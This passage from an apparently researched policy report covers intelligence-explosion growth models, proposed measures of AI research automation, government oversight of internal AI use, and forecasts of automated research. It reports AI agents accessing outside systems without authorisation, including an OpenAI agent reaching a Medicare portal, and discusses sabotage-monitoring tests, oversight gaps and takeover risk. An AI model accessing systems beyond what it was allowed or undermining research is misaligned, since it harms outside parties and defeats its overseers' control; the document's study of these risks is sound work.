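The growth formula also assumes that each improvement strengthens the workforce immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that this assumption hides the most important number, which he calls the generation time. This is how long AI progress takes to get from one system to the better system it helps build.

In the continuous formula, efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date if *r* is above 1. In the threefold case, that date is 2.7 years after automation. Ord, who works at Oxford University, proves that this cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The generation time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. For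 example, they would fit into four years if the first generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on.

Nobody in the debate expects infinite efficiency, but a delay between model generations would reduce even much smaller gains. Suppose automated researchers improved only when a new model arrived every three months. With λ at 1 and *r* at 1.5, the first-year gain would fall from 3.9-fold to 3.6-fold in the threefold case, from 15-fold to 10-fold in the sixfold case, and from 80-fold to 28-fold in the tenfold case. In the example where a jump produced roughly 100,000-fold growth, the gain would fall to about 135-fold. The largest gains therefore depend almost entirely on assuming no delay in the loop.

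This overstates the effect of training time, since a developer can immediately start using a more efficient way to run an existing model. Forethought also points out that more efficient algorithms have sped up training runs and experiments, and could keep doing so. Ord expects this to help only up to a point. He estimates that a generation can take seconds when an AI system rewrites the tools around a model, months when it improves pretraining, and decades when it develops a new way to make chips. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains.

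Ord therefore thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. As automation shortened the generation time, the growth rate would climb from its human level to a much higher one. It would stay near there until efficiency or intelligence approached some limit, and then progress would slow. The transition to the higher rate could still be dramatic, and it might matter more to a government than whether growth kept accelerating afterwards.

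He also notes that these models mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. They may therefore underestimate progress, because developers could also make each system smarter. But gains in intelligence are hard to quantify. A chess program's rating may rise steadily while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so the same progress can look constant or accelerating depending on the measure.

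### How strong the feedback is now

AI progress could start to speed itself up before research is fully automated if AI systems helped human researchers enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding people and chips.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the returns to research effort, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. They put the returns at about 1, since software efficiency, staff and chips have all been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Nobody has a good measurement of the remaining number, the effect of a more capable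 model on research. The condition holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain per point by spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% a point, so on these figures the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

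The result is sensitive to its inputs. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it is for a different model from the one in the score comparison. If the true gain is smaller, the feedback is further from the threshold. But if software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold while research inputs still triple, the returns to research effort are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the feedback would already exceed. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each extra point is becoming more valuable, because recent models help with research much more than early ones did. Their estimate is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but it is only weak evidence that one won't begin in the next few years.

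### What the models imply for one year

The same index gives a rough idea of what the first-year gains would mean in practice. If Cunningham and colleagues' relationship held, a 3.9-fold gain in efficiency would add about 9 points, a 15-fold gain about 18, and a 135-fold gain about 32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. A year of fully automated research could therefore add a little over half that difference if there was no jump in labour and software started from the slower rate. It could add twice that difference with a jump of the size in the last example and a new model every three months.

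These figures leave out new chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to compute but holds compute constant in its simulation, so software progress would have to double just to keep overall progress at its old pace. In practice, companies would keep buying chips. If training compute continued to grow four- or fivefold a year, it would add another 9 or 10 points by the same calculation.

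Higher scores may not mean equal progress in every field. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up at first in work that AI systems can check themselves, such as mathematics and programming. A speedup limited to such work could still alarm a government, because programming skill helps attackers break into computer systems.

In these models, a year of fully automated research could produce anywhere from one ordinary year of progress to several, and the size of the initial jump accounts for much of that range. The formula allows a decade of progress in the first year only with a large jump, few limits on chips or parallel work, and either very short generation times or a pace about ten times as fast from the start.

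Company data could narrow the range considerably. A company could estimate the jump by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, using AI systems as the extra labour to save money. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers helped almost as much as doubling both, compute would be a weak constraint. If it hardly helped, a million automated researchers would be much less useful than one might expect from their number.

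The companies could also publish how much compute they used to train each model since 2024, which would help settle whether software efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year. To estimate *r*, economists also need a breakdown of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much goes to running AI systems. Suppose a tenth of spending goes to running AI systems and buys ten times as much each year, while staff and experiments triple. Total research effort then grows faster than the usual estimates assume, so an *r* they put at 1 would actually be about 0.9.

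Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A generation time that stayed at three months after research sped up would rule out the most extreme growth in the first year. If it fell to a few weeks, the continuous formula, which gives larger numbers, would become a better guide.

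## What governments can see inside the companies, and what they have done so far

Officials could use figures such as Ord's generation times only if they had a legal right to ask for them. American states and the European Union have begun to pass laws granting such rights. The US federal government has not, but in 2026 it took several forceful steps towards AI companies, mostly for reasons that had little to do with automated research.

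### Why internal use is hard to see

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* how an AI system used inside a company can differ from the version that customers later buy. A public chatbot refuses dangerous requests and cannot access the company's servers. Inside the company, staff often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and they may let it change code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems.

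A product on sale also produces evidence that the company can't fully control, because customers complain about it, academics test it and competitors study it. An internal system produces no such evidence, so officials learn about it only if the company or an employee tells them, or if it causes trouble outside the company. Yet the internal system matters more to the forecast, because its work determines which products will exist later and how soon.

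### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical rules on the internal use of AI models. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review those assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of those risks every quarter.

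The EU's AI Act doesn't mention automated AI research, but it covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this includes internal deployment in the EU. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think this exemption should not protect a system that helps develop commercial models. Nobody has tested these provisions yet. A code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply, and those who sign it agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life.

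| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, if "extensive" | Yes, if "extensive" and connected to New York | Probably, if the use is in the EU |
| What do officials receive regularly? | A confidential risk summary each quarter | A confidential risk summary each quarter | A high-level safety framework, with a detailed report only for models on the market |
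| How soon must companies report serious incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The duty applies throughout the model's life |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | No equivalent register |

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. The first is that it is unclear when the rules apply, because neither state defines "extensive" use. It could depend on how many staff use a system, how many hours it runs or how much the company relies on its results. A company could describe months of automated research as testing and conclude that extensive use had not begun.

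The rules also depend on a system staying much the same between assessments. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, but each change may have been too small to report under criteria the company wrote itself. A quarterly summary would still arrive eventually, but if research ran at ten times its present pace, a quarter would hold two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

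Officials have no independent way to check what they receive. The states collect summaries but not the test results behind them. California protects employees responsible for safety who report dangers, and it requires companies to give them an anonymous way to do so. New York's act has no equivalent protection, although officials can at least use its register to see which developers to watch.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill proposed in 2025, would let officials demand code, training data and the model itself. But officials would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for, and a company that uses its system only internally might never attract their attention. The bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying models that break the rules would not cover internal use.

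Even if companies complied fully with the state laws, officials would lack the figures that matter most here. The quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk, so a company could complete them honestly without stating how much of its research was done by AI systems or whether its progress had doubled.

### The Medicare incident

A reporting deadline helps little if the company does not know what its systems have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

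The American deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they could have shortened the second delay but not the first. They might not have applied at all, because California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that injure someone, realise a catastrophic risk or involve a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The state laws also send reports to state officials, and an Australian agency would not expect to hear from them.

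The first delay is more troubling for anyone who expects a year of rapid research. OpenAI had its own agents' records and still took about two months to discover the incident. Officials who rely on the company cannot learn of an incident before it does, and automated researchers would produce far more activity for staff to search.

### How to measure automation

A more useful reporting law would have to specify what companies should count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. The later paper on intelligence explosions, also led by Alan Chan, builds on the same idea in its list of figures for governments.

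Five of the measures come from experiments. Companies would test how well AI systems do research, how they compare with people and with teams of people and AI, and how often they misbehave. Companies would also record how much less compute they need each year for the same result. In a closed environment, they would tell an AI system to sabotage experiments and see how often their monitoring caught it.

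Another two come from surveys, in which staff say how much AI helps them and what part it plays in important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Companies would collect three more from daily work: how researchers spend their time, how many faults remain in AI-written work after different amounts of human review, and how often AI systems try to undermine real research. The remaining four describe the organisation: the number and performance of its researchers, how it divides its compute between activities, the share of its research budget spent on compute, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

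Many of these measures help estimate what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or by leaving staff with too little hands-on experience to recognise mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and people would have more time to check them. Knowing what share of code AI writes is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

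No single figure would be enough to show whether a company has automated its research. For example, a company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on compute devotes 75% of its budget to compute. If it triples its compute spending and keeps the same payroll, the share rises to 90%. AI systems may be doing work it would otherwise have hired people for, or it may simply be training a bigger model. Knowing how much of its compute goes to running models internally would help distinguish the two, since automated researchers use compute this way and a bigger training run does not.

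Chan and colleagues suggest that governments start with four measures: AI's role in important decisions, attempts to undermine research, how compute is divided, and compute's share of spending. Companies would treat much of this as commercially sensitive, so officials could collect it in confidence and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide one company moving much faster than the rest, so officials would need to see each company's figures to notice an intelligence explosion at a single developer.

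Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some figures of this kind. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has named a value at which it would limit automation, and Chan's team gives no clear cut-off either. An official who saw Anthropic's AL4 share rise from 26% to 60% would know that automation had advanced but have no agreed rule for responding.

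### Which powers could reach a training run

The US government would also need the power to act on what it learned. Four existing powers could affect a training run inside a company, though Congress designed none of them for that purpose.

| Instrument | How it could affect a training run | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, or send chips to other users | Supported a reporting rule in 2023, but untested as a way to stop training |
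| Emergency economic powers | Block transactions or property in which foreigners have an interest | Common in sanctions, but untested against an American company's own research |
| Export controls | Keep models and technical knowledge from foreigners, possibly including staff | Long established for technology, but largely untested for frontier research teams |
| Procurement | Refuse a company's products and make contractors do the same | Used against Anthropic in 2026, with conflicting court rulings |

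The US government has come closest to seeing inside the companies through the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information about industries important to national defence. President Biden used the act in an October 2023 order requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to report these runs before releasing a model, so the order covered internal work. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act supported it. The government could go further by using the act to redirect chips, but doing so to stop research would invite an immediate lawsuit.

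Emergency economic powers are less suitable. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and it applies mainly to foreign property and transactions. A president could use it to cut off a foreign investor or a Chinese customer, but would have little to block if an American company trained a model with its own chips, staff and money.

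Export controls can apply inside a company. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the government put export controls on the methods behind a frontier model, a company might need licences for many of its own researchers. This could badly disrupt a project, though less so once AI systems did all the research, because the company could then exclude its foreign staff and continue.

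The courts have also stopped a president who claimed more power than Congress had given him. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. A president who halted an AI company's training on emergency grounds would face the same objection, that Congress had not given him that power. The halt might still last two months before a court ended it, which could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

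Officials can sometimes get what they want without a clear legal power. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Companies have reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products, controls their exports and can damage them in other ways. Such informal approval is hard to place on the scale of control because it can work like a permission rule without being legally binding.

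### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government's harshest action against a frontier developer, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, began with a contract dispute. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and negotiations failed.

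On 3 March 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own work and from work that contractors did for it. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts, and the results conflicted.

A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and found that Hegseth had also retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate a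 product. The majority decided that this wording did not require a hostile motive.

The government's evidence included cases in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that a possible operation would breach Claude's terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

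On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*) also thinks the chance is better than usual, given the dissent and the conflict with the California decision.

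The designation is hard to place on the scale of control. The Pentagon wanted something close to direction, since it was trying to make Anthropic drop its conditions on military use of its product. Legally, it could only stop buying from the company and require its contractors to do the same. Anthropic kept its conditions, continued to train new models and became a public company eight months later. Threatening to withhold contracts is evidently not enough to make every developer obey, at least when the developer has many other customers.

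The ruling may still matter as a precedent after the dispute ends. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that officials usually associate the law with hostile suppliers, but the ruling could let them use it against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. A safety rule that made an AI system refuse some orders could count as such a restriction. That would give developers a reason to remove safeguards, the opposite of what most advocates of government control want.

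### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Its contents resemble the audit level of the scale, but it does not count as government control because nobody can enforce it.

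The accord could still gain some legal weight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points to a slower route, in which such promises come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court could then consider them when deciding whether a developer had been negligent.

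Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 that day. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and places no duties on companies. But it also gave a White House adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, laws that use the current definition could cover more or fewer systems.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*), and is due to report within 120 days, by about 1 February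 2027. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees frontier AI largely as a security matter. However, the president's creation of the force does not by itself give it the power to order companies to do anything.

The force has at least added deadlines to the accord. Its members met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, and companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

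These milestones respond closely to the year's security incidents. None of them limits how much research AI systems may do or requires companies to tell officials how fast their research is going. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Listed companies do the same with their financial auditors, but those auditors follow legal standards and answer to a regulator, while the accord's auditors will apply standards that the companies are still writing.

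The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations, setting priorities for prosecutors and protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. The task force treats the companies more as potential victims of theft than as a source of danger, and adds no new power over their research.

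### Europe and China

The EU now has broader legal powers over frontier AI than the United States or any other Western authority. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Together these powers cover reporting, audit and, in effect, permission.

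The EU's powers are much weaker over research done outside the EU. The largest American developers can keep a new system in the United States until they are ready to sell it in Europe. If Kwon and Casper are right that internal use counts under the AI Act when it happens in the EU, a system used only in a company's American offices could remain outside the act. The Commission could later punish the company by restricting its products, but the research might be finished by then.

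China's government has more control over what its companies release than the American government does. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Newer rules require labels on AI-generated content and, since July 2026, regulate services that imitate human companions. These measures reach the permission level, and Chinese officials enforce them far more readily than American officials could enforce similar rules.

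China's 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company that kept an automated researcher to itself would face few of the rules' checks, much as in the United States. The rules are aimed more at information and social order than at runaway research. Chinese officials can also influence companies through internal Communist Party committees, state investment and pressure over which chips to buy. If they knew about a training run, they could probably intervene quickly, with less fear than US officials of a court overruling them.

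The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. China described the arrangement only as an AI dialogue. A channel could prevent one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, which would make the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe less dangerous. The channel does not oblige either side to inspect, restrict or disclose automated research.

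### Bills before the new Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the bill that would reach furthest into the companies, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department had enough staff and had issued safety rules. During the pause, a company could not train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy one it had not yet released. Afterward, it would need approval both to develop and to deploy such a model.

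The bill would let the department order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it. The restriction on those systems comes closer to addressing automated research than anything in the White House accord. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in the autumn, and a proposal this severe is much less likely to pass than a narrower one.

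Three narrower bills had taken shape by early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three members of the House, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require a licence before release. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider notable. Such an override had recently been a common demand in Washington.

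How well a licence would govern automated research would depend on when a company needed it. If companies needed one only to release a model, a developer could use an unlicensed model to build the next one, and the regulator would review each system only after it had done the research that mattered most. Amodei has proposed a power to block internal training and deployment, which would avoid this problem.

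*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take subjects away from their own committees, so even a Congress that favors an AI law could spend months deciding which committee should write it.

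The bill most likely to move quickly concerned chips. Lau and colleagues report that support grew in both parties for adding stricter export controls to the annual defence bill. These controls would bind American companies, but their purpose would be to keep chips from China, not to restrain research at home.

### What prompted governments to act

Each government action so far had an identifiable trigger, so the record allows a rough test of the forecast. The most aggressive action, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March 2026, followed a dispute over military use, specifically weapons and surveillance. At the time, Claude was leading only 1% of the company's research. A government that wants unrestricted use of a technology may try to control its maker long before the technology can improve itself.

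Security concerns prompted the widest range of responses. The Commerce Department cited national security in its June order, which made Anthropic cut off foreign users. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and its first milestones deal with that problem. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models among the reasons for growing demands that Congress intervene.

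Concern about jobs has had a more visible effect on voters than on federal policy. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined several complaints, so the poll does not measure how many voters were thinking of unemployment and how many of electricity bills or safety. Job losses also helped inspire proposals for public ownership, but none has become law.

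The EU's new powers took effect on a date lawmakers had set when they passed the AI Act in 2024, not in response to a sudden event. California and New York also wrote internal use into their laws in 2025, before the year's best-known incidents. These are the clearest cases of governments preparing in advance. The state laws mostly created reporting duties, while the EU law created stronger powers.

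Automated research has not yet clearly prompted a binding act by any of these governments. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, and the White House accord came 17 days after his essay. But Trump rejected a slowdown, and the accord's milestones do not limit research speed. The strongest link may be indirect. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

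This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because officials have seen only partial automation and few of the companies' figures on it. They can still respond when an AI agent turns up in a government portal, and this will have more chances to happen if companies hand more of their research to agents. Automated research could therefore lead to government control through a series of security incidents, even if no official ever saw a measurement of its speed.

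## Probabilities that forecasters give to each step

The chance that automated research will lead to government control depends first on when AI systems take over the research. Several people have given odds on this since spring 2026, but their odds are for different events.

Clark asks when a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project uses a harder test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Mowshowitz gives his odds on this milestone in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Kokotajlo gave a figure for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion with Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind.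 OpenAI has a target date, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

| Who and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best people without AI | Likely during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
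| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | The same | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI systems do all AI research | Slightly over 50% for 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI systems complete research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028, with no probability |

Clark's event could happen well before full automation. A company might have a model that could train a successor by itself, but keep its researchers because they would train a better one. Clark gives 2027 only 30% because he thinks AI research needs some creativity, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new. Such a delay would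 be good evidence for LeCun's view of language models.

OpenAI met its previous target, a research intern by September 2026, but it defined the milestone and judged the result itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to the 18 months between September 2026 and March 2028, OpenAI would get its automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031. AI experts underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated it by more.

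### The mid-2028 extrapolation

Chan and colleagues get their date by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024. Three months of full-time work is roughly 500 hours. The date when AI systems reach a 500-hour horizon depends on the starting horizon and the doubling time.

| Starting point | Reaches 500 hours if it doubles every three months | Reaches 500 hours if it doubles every four months |
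|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, METR's tests, February 2026 | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 hours at 80% success, METR's tests, April 2026 | Early 2028 | August 2028 |
| 16 minutes at 80% success, real tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |

Mid-2028 is a reasonable reading of METR's tests if a company needs its AI systems to succeed four times out of five. Starting from Naam's 16-minute figure delays the date by at least a year and a half. Even this later date assumes that performance improves as fast on real work as on tests, which Naam disputes. A system that could finish a three-month project might still need a person to choose the project, so Chan and colleagues' date is not a forecast of full automation.

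### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

Kokotajlo's group publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to see how it responds to evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

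The scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They graded their own predictions, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February rather than 65%.

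Their forecasts then moved much earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave dates for an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than he had expected. He had also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because he was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

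*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, hardly changed the dates. That month, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November he expected one in 2027, so his date for automating all of AI research was earlier than the date he had given in April for automating only the coding. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

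METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the company five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

They then tried several ways of predicting the superhuman AI researcher:

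- Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the rise in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Running their own model, and keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

These results agree partly because they are based on much of the same evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures. If Anthropic's true acceleration were only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, much of the reason for the November revision would disappear. A result that was very unlikely under a model is also a reason to distrust the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion, and they warned that they had published in a hurry and might have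 made mistakes.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks the companies' own statements should already have persuaded them, so METR's report should not have changed anyone's mind so much. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down.

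### When AI might surpass people at everything

AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work is more likely to alarm a government than AI that is good only at AI research. Lifland and colleagues individually forecast probabilities from 35% to 65% that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Paul Christiano gave similar odds in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling it. He put the risk of an AI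 takeover within the year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying he had changed his mind because AI systems had recently become much better at research in mathematics and computer science, and because METR's report on Anthropic had come out. Christiano added that his most obvious past mistake had been to expect slower progress. His forecast and Lifland and colleagues' therefore share an important source and should not count as two independent confirmations of a short timeline.

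Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI systems working with a fixed supply of chips will produce roughly ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for such powerful feedback is too weak to justify high confidence. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for "full automation" is 2040, though the term could mean automation of all work or only of AI research. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

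Erdil's 10–20% and Clark's 60% are compatible, because Clark's figure covers only the automation of research, while Erdil's also requires an enormous acceleration. If the true probabilities are 60% for Clark's forecast and 15% for Erdil's, automation would lead to such an acceleration about a quarter of the time, ignoring the small difference between their deadlines.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

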